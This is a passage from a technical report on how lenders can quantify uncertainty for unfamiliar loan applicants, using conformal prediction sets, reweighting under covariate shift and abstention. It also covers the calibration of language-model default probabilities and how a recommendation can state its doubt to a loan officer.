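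The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each outcome, so that the threshold for "default" comes only from loans that defaulted. With 50 defaults and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the 46th lowest score (0.9 × 51 = 45.9, rounded up). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that puts coverage among future defaulters between 90% and 92%, if they resemble past ones. With fewer than nine defaults, no finite threshold reaches 90%, and every set has to include "default".

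Take 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom default, and a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.8. If the log-odds of default are normally distributed among both repayers and defaulters, with equal spread, class-by-class calibration gives:

| Prediction set | Default probability | Repay | Default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay only | below 2.3% | 4,404 | 50 | 1.1% |
| Both | 2.3% to 10.6% | 4,146 | 218 | 5.0% |
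| Default only | above 10.6% | 950 | 232 | 19.6% |

The sets cover 90% of defaulters and 90% of repayers, as intended, but four out of five applicants whose set contains only "default" would repay. That set means only that the applicant's score would be unusually high for a repayer, not that she will probably default.

For familiar applicants, a prediction set gives the lender less information than a calibrated default probability does. The middle group contains 44% of all applicants, and a lender that breaks even at 10% would profit from lending to them as a group, so referring them all would make little sense. Conformal prediction is more useful if its sets widen when past loans provide little evidence about an applicant, but the basic version doesn't do that.

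### When the calibration loans are all approved loans

The basic version uses the same threshold for everyone, so any applicant, familiar or unfamiliar, with a predicted default risk of 1% gets a set containing only "repay". In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with a predicted risk of 5%, every set would contain only "repay". Those sets would be correct for 96% of the familiar applicants and 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

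Overall coverage also fails if the lender has outcomes only for loans it approved. Applicants like those it used to refuse default more often, so their true outcomes tend to have higher scores than those of the calibration loans. The ranks of these scores are no longer equally likely, and more than 10% of the scores exceed the threshold.

A related problem can arise when one borrower has several loans. If some are in the training data and others are in the calibration data, the model predicts those calibration loans unusually well, and the threshold comes out too low for new borrowers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured this effect with repeated readings from the same engines. Splitting each engine's readings between training and calibration lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points and made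 the prediction intervals 10% to 30% narrower. A lender can avoid the problem by keeping all of a borrower's loans in the same dataset.

Even a perfectly representative calibration sample guarantees coverage only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by always containing the true outcome for the people it has memorised and never for the rest.

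### Giving past loans different weights

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift. Each loan gets a weight w(x), which is how common its characteristics x are among current applicants divided by how common they are among the calibration loans. The new applicant gets a weight in the same way. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

share of loan i = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

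share of the applicant = w(x) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The threshold is the lowest score t for which the loans scoring t or less have a combined share of at least 1 − α, where α is the error allowance, here 10%. The applicant's share is counted at an infinitely high score because her outcome isn't known yet. When all weights are 1, the threshold is again the 900th score.

Suppose freelancers are one in 10,000 past borrowers but 1.5% of current applicants. A freelancer then has a weight of 150. A sample of 999 calibration loans probably contains no freelancers, so all its weights are close to 1. The freelancer's share of the total weight is 150 / (999 + 150), or 13%. The loans hold the other 87%, which is less than the required 90%, so no finite threshold exists and the set must contain both outcomes, whatever default probability the model predicts.

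The threshold rises gradually as the applicant's weight grows:

| Applicant's weight | Applicant's share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 900th score |
| 50 | 4.8% | 945th score |
| 100 | 9.1% | 990th score |
| 111 | 10.0% | 999th score |
| 150 | 13.1% | none: both outcomes |

The result changes if three of the 999 loans went to freelancers. Each of those three also has a weight of 150, so the applicant's share of the total weight falls to 9.4%. The threshold is now finite, but loans scoring above it can have a combined share of at most 0.6%, so it must be at least as high as the scores of all three freelancers. If one of them defaulted after the model had estimated his risk of default at 5%, the threshold is at least 0.95.

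Class-by-class calibration makes the sets widen much sooner, because each threshold is based on fewer loans. With 50 defaulted loans of weight 1, an applicant whose weight is above 5.6 has more than 10% of the total weight, so her set always includes "default", however low her default probability. This already affects types of applicants only six times as common now as among past borrowers. Lenders would need many more defaulted loans for calibration before the method could support approving such people.

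Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five characteristics. The outcome is a number, so the method gives an interval instead of a set. They split the data at random 5,000 times and drew some of the test cases unevenly to create a covariate shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. The true weights, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift, raised coverage to 90.8%. Weights estimated by a classifier that compared old cases with new ones gave 91.0%.

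Weighting made coverage vary more from one split to the next, because a few cases with large weights dominate the threshold. A rough measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the earlier example where freelancers rise from 2% to 20%, about 20 of the 999 calibration loans went to freelancers. Each of those loans has a weight of 10, and each of the others has a weight of 0.82. The effective size is about 376, which means the weighted threshold is roughly as uncertain as one from 376 unweighted loans.

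### Where the weights fail

The guarantee requires that every kind of current applicant could have appeared among the calibration loans. If the lender has never lent to freelancers, their weight is infinite. Using that weight puts both repayment and default in every freelancer's prediction set, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help the lender decide.

Estimated weights often hide how much an applicant differs from past borrowers. In the wing-noise test, one type of classifier gave about 2% of cases a 100% probability of being new, which made their weights infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. If a lender with equal numbers of past and current cases did the same, no weight could exceed 99. An applicant at that limit would have a share of 99 / (999 + 99), or 9%, and her prediction set could contain a single outcome.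 The cap keeps the calculation stable, but here it also removes the warning that she is unlike any past borrower.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that Tibshirani and colleagues' method needs covariate shift to hold and the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well. Lending can violate the first condition even when applicants' recorded characteristics haven't changed. In the earlier example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment, every weight is 1, so weighting has no effect. If all these applicants get "repay" alone, coverage among them drops from 95% to 90% when the lender stops the manual check.

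A different weighting scheme, localized conformal prediction, gives more weight to past cases close to the new one. It aims for coverage to hold roughly among similar applicants as well as overall. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it alongside the method for covariate shift. Using it for loans again requires deciding how large a difference in income is equivalent to a different occupation.

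### Abstaining without nearby evidence

None of the datasets named in the following studies contains loans, so the results show how the methods can behave but not how well they would work in lending. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) comes closest to the problem of unfamiliar applicants. It predicts properties of molecules, such as toxicity, in five datasets and tests on the 15% of molecules farthest from the average.

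Their method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the past cases resemble the new ones on average across many features. It limits every weight to 30 so that no single past case can dominate. The selective version also abstains on new cases that the past cases can't match, then recalculates the weights for the rest.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues set targets from 50% to 90% and averaged the gap between target and actual coverage. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

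| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights gave worse coverage than no weights, which shows that bad estimates can do real harm. The selective version did best on every dataset, but the comparison favors it because it kept only half of the test molecules, presumably the easier half, while the other methods had to cover all of them. Even so, it missed its targets on BBB-Martins by an average of 21 points.

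The researchers decided in advance to keep 50% of the molecules. A lender that did the same would abstain on half its applicants even if only 2% were unfamiliar, and if 70% were unfamiliar, it would still issue prediction sets for many of them. A lender would need to base the share on the evidence, for instance by abstaining whenever it has fewer than a chosen number of similar past loans.

The abstention step matters because kernel mean matching leaves out the new case's own weight when it calculates the threshold. In Tibshirani and colleagues' formula, that weight forces both outcomes into the freelancer's set. Without it, an unfamiliar case that passes the selection can get a confident prediction of a single outcome.

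### Buying a few new outcomes

Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled applications alone can't generally repair class-by-class coverage. Like Zhao's proof, theirs compares two worlds that fit the same data. In one, freelancers never default, and in the other some do. A method that covers 90% of defaulters in both worlds has to include "default" in many freelancers' sets, which makes those sets larger than necessary in the first world. More applications don't help, because they don't show who will default. The proof allows any kind of change between past borrowers and new applicants, so it doesn't rule out methods that assume covariate shift.

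The alternative is to collect outcomes from the new population. Han and colleagues calculate the thresholds from these outcomes alone, and set them high enough to allow for an unlucky sample. If a lender wants to be 95% confident that its sets cover at least 90% of both future repayers and future defaulters, the smallest number of cases m per outcome follows from

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05 / 4

which gives 42. With fewer than 42 defaulted loans, "default" stays in every set. If 20% of freelancers default, the lender has to make about 210 loans to see 42 defaults. At the gain of $100 and loss of $900 assumed earlier, this costs about $21,000. A precise threshold needs many more cases, since halving its error takes about four times as many outcomes.

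In Han and colleagues' experiments with images and recordings of human actions, prediction sets with good overall coverage could still fail severely for single classes. Separate thresholds for each class, set from old data, helped under some shifts and failed under others. They worked when only the frequency of each class changed. In credit, an example would be a rise in the default rate while defaulters and repayers each looked the same as before.

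Audited conformal prediction, Zhou and colleagues' method, uses new outcomes to find where the old model fails. Half of the new cases are used to train a second model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is right. The other half are used to set the threshold. In one version, the second model's estimates replace the old model's probabilities, and in another, they are used to sort people into groups, each with its own guarantee.

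Two of the four authors work at Capital One, a US bank, but the tests use artificial data, tumour images and photographs. In the tumour test, 90% of the images came from the hospital whose images were used to train the old model, and 10% came from another. The researchers used between 200 and 2,000 new labelled images. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short of that on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered those images better without making the sets much larger. Retraining the old model on the new images produced needlessly large sets.

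The benefit may be smaller for loans. When defaults are rare, the old model gives almost everyone a default probability below 50%, so it predicts repayment for them and is right whenever they repay. Predicting whether it is right then means predicting repayment, and the second model becomes an ordinary default model trained on a small sample. Using the old score as an input helps, but the second model still needs examples of defaults. Out of 1,000 new loans, perhaps 20 might go to unfamiliar borrowers. Splitting them evenly leaves ten for training and ten for setting the threshold, with about two defaults in each group if the default rate is 20%.

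*ShiftBench* (Salian, 2026) applies statistical tests that either certify a whole group, instead of one applicant, or abstain. Certification means that the group's positive predictive value is high enough even after a covariate shift. If "repay" counts as positive, this value is the share of applicants predicted to repay who do, which is closer to what a lender wants to know than coverage is.

Across 38 datasets and nine methods, *ShiftBench* recorded no false certifications in 19,600 trials where the true value lay exactly at the limit. Tests that never make this mistake are usually very cautious and abstain often. Salian warns that the lower bound from weighted conformal prediction may certify too many groups when used directly as a certification test. The published abstract doesn't name the datasets, so the result can't count as evidence about loans.

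### Coverage during Covid

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied how the pandemic affected prediction sets. Lee used a supply-chain benchmark with eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. Lee trained boosted-tree models on records from before February 2020, set the thresholds with half of the records from February to July, and tested on later records. The target coverage was 90%, and Lee repeated each task with 50 models, each trained with a different random seed.

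Coverage on the later records averaged 12%, 14% and 22% on three of the eight tasks, was between 73% and 87% on four others, and stayed at 99.9% on the last. On the three worst tasks the prediction sets also shrank, so a user would have seen more confident predictions just as they became wrong. Standard measures of change, including the population stability index, showed a shift in all eight tasks but were almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

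The model's dependence on a single input was a better guide to the loss of coverage. Across 16 tasks, the top input's share of importance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that loss. In two of the three worst-affected tasks, the model relied mainly on a sales document number, and few of the numbers in the later records had appeared in training. A credit model that relied on application numbers would have a similar weakness. But Lee excluded tasks with three or fewer possible outcomes from the main result, because the proposed mechanism doesn't work the same way for them. The measure is therefore untested for predicting whether a borrower will repay or default, which has only two outcomes.

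Lee also tried adaptive recalibration, which makes the sets larger after misses and smaller after hits. It raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points, but on one of them the sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee considers only one of the three tasks usable after recalibration, another task where the sets contain about 30% of 45 possible answers. When there are only two possible outcomes, a set that grows this way contains both, so the lender has no recommendation.

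Adaptive recalibration would also react slowly in lending. If the default probability covers the next 12 months, the lender can't confirm a repayment until a year after the application. Defaults can show up sooner, so the results overstate the share of misses unless the lender waits for the whole group to reach 12 months.

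## Language models that advise on credit

The detectors and prediction sets described so far compare an applicant with the loans a model learned from. A lender that asks a language model for advice can't make that comparison. Language models such as GPT-4o and Gemma learn to predict what text comes next by training on huge collections of text. That text may not record how the lender's borrowers repaid, but the model will still give a default probability for any applicant.

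### How the application reaches the model

The simplest way to get a credit assessment from a language model is to write the application out as text. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, listing each field, such as annual income or loan purpose, with its value. They asked the model for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, with a short explanation. An answer of 0.85 means a default probability of 15%.

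Language models can also read documents that don't fit into a table. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, reviewed 60 papers and found systems that work from analyst reports and company disclosures. In some of these systems, the language model only turns the text into risk indicators, which a tree-based model combines with the other data.

In a third arrangement, a purpose-built model calculates the default probability and the language model only explains it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which several conventional models produce the score and a language model writes the accompanying text.

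### What "unfamiliar" means for a language model

A credit model learns its default rates from one lender's loans, so the training data determine which population its probabilities describe. For a language model, the prompt has to specify the population. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on questions about people in the US census data, and began each prompt with the survey, the country and the year. They explain that one set of scores generally can't be calibrated for several populations at once. In Tiwari's Lending Club data, 15.75% of the 2018 loans defaulted, while 66% of Monedo's random loans in Spain fell at least three months behind. If the prompt doesn't name the lender, a language model gives an identical application the same probability in both places, and that probability will be badly wrong in at least one of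 them.

An applicant can be familiar to the lender but not to the language model, or the other way round. A lender that has never served freelancers has no data on whether they repay, but a language model has probably learned from many texts that their incomes are irregular. It may also have learned that twelve missed payments are a worse sign than four, which boosted trees can't learn from data on borrowers who missed at most four. But such texts rarely reveal how many freelancers default on a $5,000 loan from this lender, so the model may learn the direction of an effect from them but not its size.

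Lenders can't check this with the detectors from the earlier sections, because they don't have a table of the language model's training cases to compare the applicant with. A detector built on the lender's own loans still shows whether the lender has relevant experience, but not what evidence is behind the language model's number.

Public loan data create the opposite problem, since a language model may have seen the test cases during training. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, checked for this by comparing 24 well-known datasets with eight published after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.731 on the old datasets and 0.664 on the new ones. The average AUC of TabPFN, which received 16 labelled examples from each dataset, also fell, from 0.736 to 0.693. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are harder. That probably explains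 much of the drop, but GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell more than TabPFN's, and eight datasets are too few to rule out memorisation.

### Asking, reading and sampling

A lender can get a probability from a language model by asking for a number, by reading the model's internal probabilities, or by repeating the question and counting the answers. These methods measure different things, and they can give different results for the same applicant.

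When the lender asks for a probability of default, the model writes "10%" as it writes any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the prompt, not by counting loans. The number may reflect a great deal of knowledge about credit, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches an actual default rate.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To read these internal probabilities, Cruz and colleagues ended their prompts with a multiple-choice question and took the probabilities of the answers A and B. Suppose A stands for repayment and has a probability of 63%, B stands for default and has 7%, and the remaining 30% is spread over other tokens. The default probability is then 7 / (63 + 7), or 10%. This measures how likely the model is to write B rather than A, which depends on the format of the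 question as well as on the applicant. Some developers also don't give customers access to token probabilities.

In the last method, the lender asks the model "Will this applicant default?" a hundred times, with random sampling turned on, and counts how often the answer is yes. If the model answers with a single token and the sampling follows its probabilities unchanged, the count is a slower way of estimating those probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the count also reflects variation in the reasoning. In both cases, the count measures how consistent the model's answers are. For an applicant with a 10% chance of default, a model that correctly judges repayment more likely may answer "no" all hundred times, and the count would then suggest a default probability of zero.

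*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated answers to estimate a model's expected accuracy on a question, which is the share of its possible answers that are correct. This number is useful for a maths problem, but for a loan it depends on whether the applicant will repay, which nobody knows yet. When 80 of 100 answers predict repayment, the model's expected accuracy is 80% if the applicant repays and 20% if she defaults, and neither figure is her probability of default.

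### How well language models rank borrowers

AlMarri and colleagues compared three small language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 396,000 Lending Club loans. LightGBM learned from 80% of the loans, and the test used the rest. The language models received the same 21 fields but no examples of past loans:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
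| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 |
| LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B combined | 0.70 |

A model that reaches 0.67 without being given any loan outcomes clearly contains some relevant knowledge. But the 21 fields include the interest rate and the A-to-G grade that Lending Club gave each loan, and both already reflect its assessment of the risk. The grade influenced all three language models more than any other field did. Part of their success therefore comes from repeating that assessment, and the study doesn't show how well the grade alone would have ranked the loans. A language model would have less information about an applicant whom no other model has rated.

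The comparison also shows that the language models hadn't learned how much a loan's term matters. The term, either 36 or 60 months, was the third most important field for LightGBM, but it hardly affected Gemma's predictions and had no measurable effect on Qwen's.

Other tests on loan data had similar results, though performance can depend heavily on the prompt. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave a language model a few examples and tested it on data about credit-card customers. It reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest, another tree-based method. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) first used a prompt that told GPT to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment. On Lending Club loans, the AUC was 0.505, no better than guessing.

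Good results on one task are also weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine language models on 15 datasets from healthcare, finance and public policy, and found that most did not maintain strong accuracy across fields. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, created 316 tasks from 31 datasets by asking models to predict different columns of the same tables. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 on the main task of each dataset, but the results ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9. Only 19% of the variation was between datasets, and the rest was between columns within a dataset. Even if a language model predicts missed card payments well, a lender still has to test it separately on small-business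 loans.

Ren and colleagues propose checking how much a model's scores vary from person to person, which requires no outcome data. The more the scores varied, the better the model tended to rank people. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. The check can expose a model that gives every applicant nearly the same score, but a standard deviation of 0.4 would be a poor target for a lender. If 5% of borrowers default, a calibrated model's scores can't have a standard deviation above √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.22, so scores that vary more than that must be miscalibrated, even if they rank people well.

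A lender without any outcomes of its own needs to know how much data a language model can replace. Grushina and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did roughly as well as TabPFN with 16 labelled examples, which a lender could collect in days once its first loans had fallen due. Their table and text give different averages, and their scoring favours the language models. They replaced every AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, which assumes that the user would know when to reverse the ranking. A lender with no outcomes wouldn't know when to do this.

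### Calibration of the probabilities

Most of these lending tests measure only ranking. The best evidence on whether the probabilities are right comes from other data about people.

Cruz and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave scores too close to the middle of the range. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, gave scores too close to 0% or 100%. When Cruz and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for a number instead, calibration improved substantially and ranking became slightly worse. A lender that wants to use the score as a probability should therefore start by asking the model for a number.

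Ren and colleagues also used token probabilities but found a different kind of error. In many tasks, nearly all the scores were too high or nearly all were too low, and the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model can rank applicants correctly by risk and still overestimate or underestimate how often they default. If its default probabilities are all 20 percentage points too high, a lender that refuses applicants above 10% will refuse everyone.

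*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

One of the six sets resembles credit scoring because it asks about individuals whose outcome is uncertain. The model receives a person's sex and age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Models that reason before they answer were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Over all the life-expectancy questions, the reasoning models' average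 confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models.

This is good evidence that a language model can be overconfident about an outcome that is hard to predict, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar applicants. Narrowing the range from 20 years to one makes a guess less likely to be right even for someone who has memorized the life tables, so the test varies data noise. An unfamiliar applicant mainly adds model uncertainty. To test that, researchers would have to ask about groups that have little coverage in the model's training data but whose true rates are known.

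### Tests of newer models

The lending studies above mostly use small models or models from 2024. *ProbabilityBench*, whose credit memos come with exact default probabilities, includes much newer ones. It compares 16 models, eight of which are general language models and eight of which are "decision models" built to return probabilities. Each model receives 25 example memos with their outcomes before it judges a new one. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true default probability p and the model's estimate q:

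KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero when the estimate is exact. For the memo with a true default probability of 12.3%, an estimate of 5% scores 0.041 and an estimate of 30% scores 0.088. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average score on the credit memos, and Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest to run. The benchmark also tested how much examples help. The credit estimates of Jev, another decision model, improved when it received more examples.

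The result shows that a current language model can produce better default probabilities than models built for the purpose, at least when a short memo and a few examples contain the relevant information. But the companies are simulated, and they default according to rules the researchers wrote. The examples also come from the same simulation as the test cases, whereas a lender assessing its first freelancer has no examples of similar applicants.

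*ConfidenceBench* (2026) suggests that progress in calibration is uneven. It compares confidence with accuracy for many recent models, though not on lending decisions. The expected calibration error, where lower is better, was 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester was better calibrated than any of them. Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so lenders who choose a cheap model to process many applications can't assume that a newer version is better calibrated.

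### One threshold, two prompts

Suppose a lender refers an application to a person whenever the language model's confidence in its recommendation is below 50%. This rule depends on 50% meaning the same thing every time, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that it may not. They took five models' answers to general-knowledge questions and measured the token probability of those same answers after different prompts. The average was 14.9% when only the question came before the answer, and 73.2% after a prompt that asked for the best guess and the probability that it was correct.

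If a credit model's scores moved as much, the lender's rule would refer most applications with the short prompt and automatically approve or refuse most of them with the longer one, even though the applicants were the same. In Kim and Kang's tests, the scores were too low in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset with the short prompt, and too high in all 20 with the longer one.

Moving the threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by confidence. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.568 with the short prompt and 0.757 with the longer one. If the lender always referred the 5% of applications with the lowest confidence, the reviewers' workload would stay constant, but changing the prompt would change which applicants were referred. Most of the change came from the prompt's instructions, which a lender's staff might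 rewrite to make the explanations friendlier. A lender that uses such a threshold has to treat the prompt and the model version as part of the scoring system, and set the threshold again whenever either changes.

Asking the model to state a probability avoids relying on token probabilities, but models often round the numbers they state, which can put many applicants exactly at a lender's cutoff. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the chat models' stated probabilities were rounded, as were 61% of the reasoning models'. Suppose a model gives 300 of 1,000 applicants a default probability of 5%, 400 of them 10%, and 300 of them 15%. The lender turns down 300 people if its software refuses anyone above 10%, but 700 if it refuses anyone at 10% or more.

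### Correcting the scores with repayment data

Errors that all go in the same direction are the easiest to correct. A lender with some outcomes can fit a curve that converts the language model's probabilities into observed default rates:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

If borrowers with a score of 30% default 5% of the time, and b is 1, then a is about −2.1. The same correction turns a score of 60% into 16% and 10% into 1.3%. It doesn't change the ranking as long as b is positive, so it can't improve the AUC of the prompt that scored 0.505.

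The correction also makes the language model's scores depend on the lender's past borrowers again. Suppose the model gives freelancers a default probability of 30%, and their true rate is 20%. The curve, which the lender fitted to salaried employees, lowers the 30% to 5%, turning an overestimate of 10 percentage points into an underestimate of 15. A lender with a 10% cutoff would now approve freelancers and lose money on them. The same correction would be right if the model overestimated freelancers' risk as much as it did employees', but the lender can't tell whether it did without outcomes for freelancers.

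### Telling the model that an applicant is unusual

Another possible remedy is to run a detector on the application and add its result to the prompt, for example by stating that the lender has only three similar past loans. Datta and Prahallad tested a related approach, which they recommend. They used a conventional classifier to build the language model's prompt, hoping it would supply the ranking ability the language model lacked. However, their signal concerned the borrower's risk rather than the lack of evidence that a detector would flag.

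If an application is flagged as unusual, a language model could easily take the flag as a bad sign. If it then raises the default probability from 8% to 15%, a lender with a 10% cutoff will refuse the applicant instead of looking more closely. Adding the flag also changes the prompt, which can move the scores by itself. A lender can check for both effects by submitting the same applications with and without the flag, and by adding the flag to some ordinary applications at random. The flag works as intended if it leads to more referrals while the default probabilities stay about the same.

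In a simpler design, the lender's software refers every flagged application to a person, regardless of what the language model writes about it. The detector may still be wrong, but the prompt no longer affects whether the lender acts on its warning.

### Leaving the probability to a purpose-built model

In Tiwari's system, the probability comes entirely from the boosted-tree model rather than the language layer. Fixed rules then label it low risk below 15%, medium risk from 15% up to 30%, and high risk at 30% or above. This makes the score reproducible and lets the lender test its calibration on past loans. The labels lose some information, since 22% and 24% both count as medium risk although they fall on opposite sides of the system's 23% cutoff. An applicant unlike the training data who scores 5% also gets the same "low risk" label as a familiar applicant with that score.

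The language model can still introduce errors when it explains the result. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* documents one repeatable failure in the explanations but doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. It advises lenders to calibrate the score first, because a wrong probability also puts the applicant in the wrong risk band, and to check each explanation after the model writes it.

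Language models are unreliable even at explaining their own predictions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each field in a loan application makes repayment more or less likely, or has no effect. They then measured how each field affected the model's predictions. When the prompt also asked for a reason, Gemma-2-9B's answers matched its behaviour for 8 of 12 numerical fields, and Qwen-2.5-7B's for only 3. Random guessing would match about 4. The researchers suspect that the models base their answers on the fields' names rather than on how they use the fields. Such an explanation can sound right to a loan officer because the officer and the model rely on the same general ideas about credit.

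When language models describe a score, they are especially likely to convey its uncertainty poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put probabilities into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 at conveying how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain that estimate was. If a credit model gives a language model "5%, based on three similar loans", the language model's text may convey the 5% accurately but convey poorly how uncertain an estimate based on three loans is.

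A purpose-built model also has blind spots. A language model that only explains the score will explain the boosted trees' 27% for the applicant with 12 missed payments. A separate estimate from the language model might be more useful. If it gave 80%, the gap would suggest that the case needs a closer look, whereas averaging the two to about 54% would hide the disagreement. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues tested only the combined prediction, which ranked borrowers less well than LightGBM alone. They didn't test whether LightGBM's errors were larger for the borrowers on whom the two models disagreed most.

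## How a recommendation should state its doubt

Before a loan officer opens an application, the lender's software may have calculated a default probability, an ensemble variance, a count of similar past loans and a prediction set. The officer sees only a few lines on a screen, so the lender has to choose what to show. A bad choice can make the calculations useless to the officer.

### Two recommendations for one applicant

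Take an applicant who moved to the country half a year ago. She has a steady salary and four months of credit history. The lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 10%. Its software could show the officer either of the following recommendations, in which all the figures are invented. The first is bare:

> 6%, approve.

The second is a full statement:

> The model estimates a 6% chance that the applicant will default within 12 months, below the 10% cutoff. Only 40 past borrowers had a similar salary and less than six months of credit history, and two of them defaulted. Default rates from about 1% to 17% are compatible with that record, but this range doesn't account for differences between those borrowers and people new to the country. Her salary, debts and loan size are common among past borrowers, but her credit history is unusually short. A short history is not in itself a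 sign of risk, and hers shows no missed payments. The 6% is uncertain because data is scarce, and even an exact estimate would leave open whether she repays. The lender could learn more about her from a credit report from her previous country or a year of bank statements. Repayment records from more new arrivals would improve the estimate for later applicants.

The full statement specifies that the 6% is the chance of default within 12 months. The chance over a five-year loan would be higher.

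The recommendation also gives a range for the default probability, here 1% to 17%. With the gain of $100 and loss of $900 assumed earlier, the expected profit on a loan is $100 − $1,000 × p, where p is the default probability. That is $40 at the estimate of 6%, but it could be anywhere from a gain of $90 at 1% to a loss of $70 at 17%. An officer who reads only "6%, approve" can't distinguish this applicant from one whose estimate is based on 4,000 similar past loans and has a range of 5% to 7%.

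A range is of little use unless the officer knows what it covers, which here is the default rate in a group of borrowers. If the software printed the lowest and highest scores from an ensemble instead, the range might be 5% to 7% for her too, because models of the same type can produce similar scores without evidence.

When a recommendation names the unfamiliar input, the loan officer can judge whether it matters, which a detector can't do. Listing the familiar inputs also helps the officer judge, because it shows which parts of the application the past loans cover.

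The officer can tell from the sentence about scarce data that it may be worth looking for more evidence. For an applicant whose 50% estimate is based on 5,000 similar loans, the recommendation would instead say that the estimate is well supported and that data from more such loans would hardly change it.

The last two sentences distinguish evidence about the applicant from evidence about similar applicants. Her bank statements could help with today's decision, though the officer may have to weigh them without the model. Repayment records from other new arrivals will come too late to affect her application.

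*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for attaching doubt to particular statements. If an answer contains four claims and three are correct, a confidence of 0.7 for the whole answer doesn't tell the reader which claim to check. The paper's method splits a language model's answer into short claims and gives each a calibrated confidence. With GPT-4o, this reduced the expected calibration error to 0.006 on trivia questions. On questions built around common misconceptions, the error was 0.412, because the model stated false claims confidently and the method reproduced that confidence. A widespread but mistaken belief about new arrivals could cause the same problem in a credit assessment.

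A lender can avoid some of this by having ordinary software fill in a fixed template with the 6%, the 40 loans and the two defaults from the lender's records. A language model could still summarise the officer's documents, but it would not describe how uncertain the estimate is, because language models do that poorly.

### A short history is not a bad history

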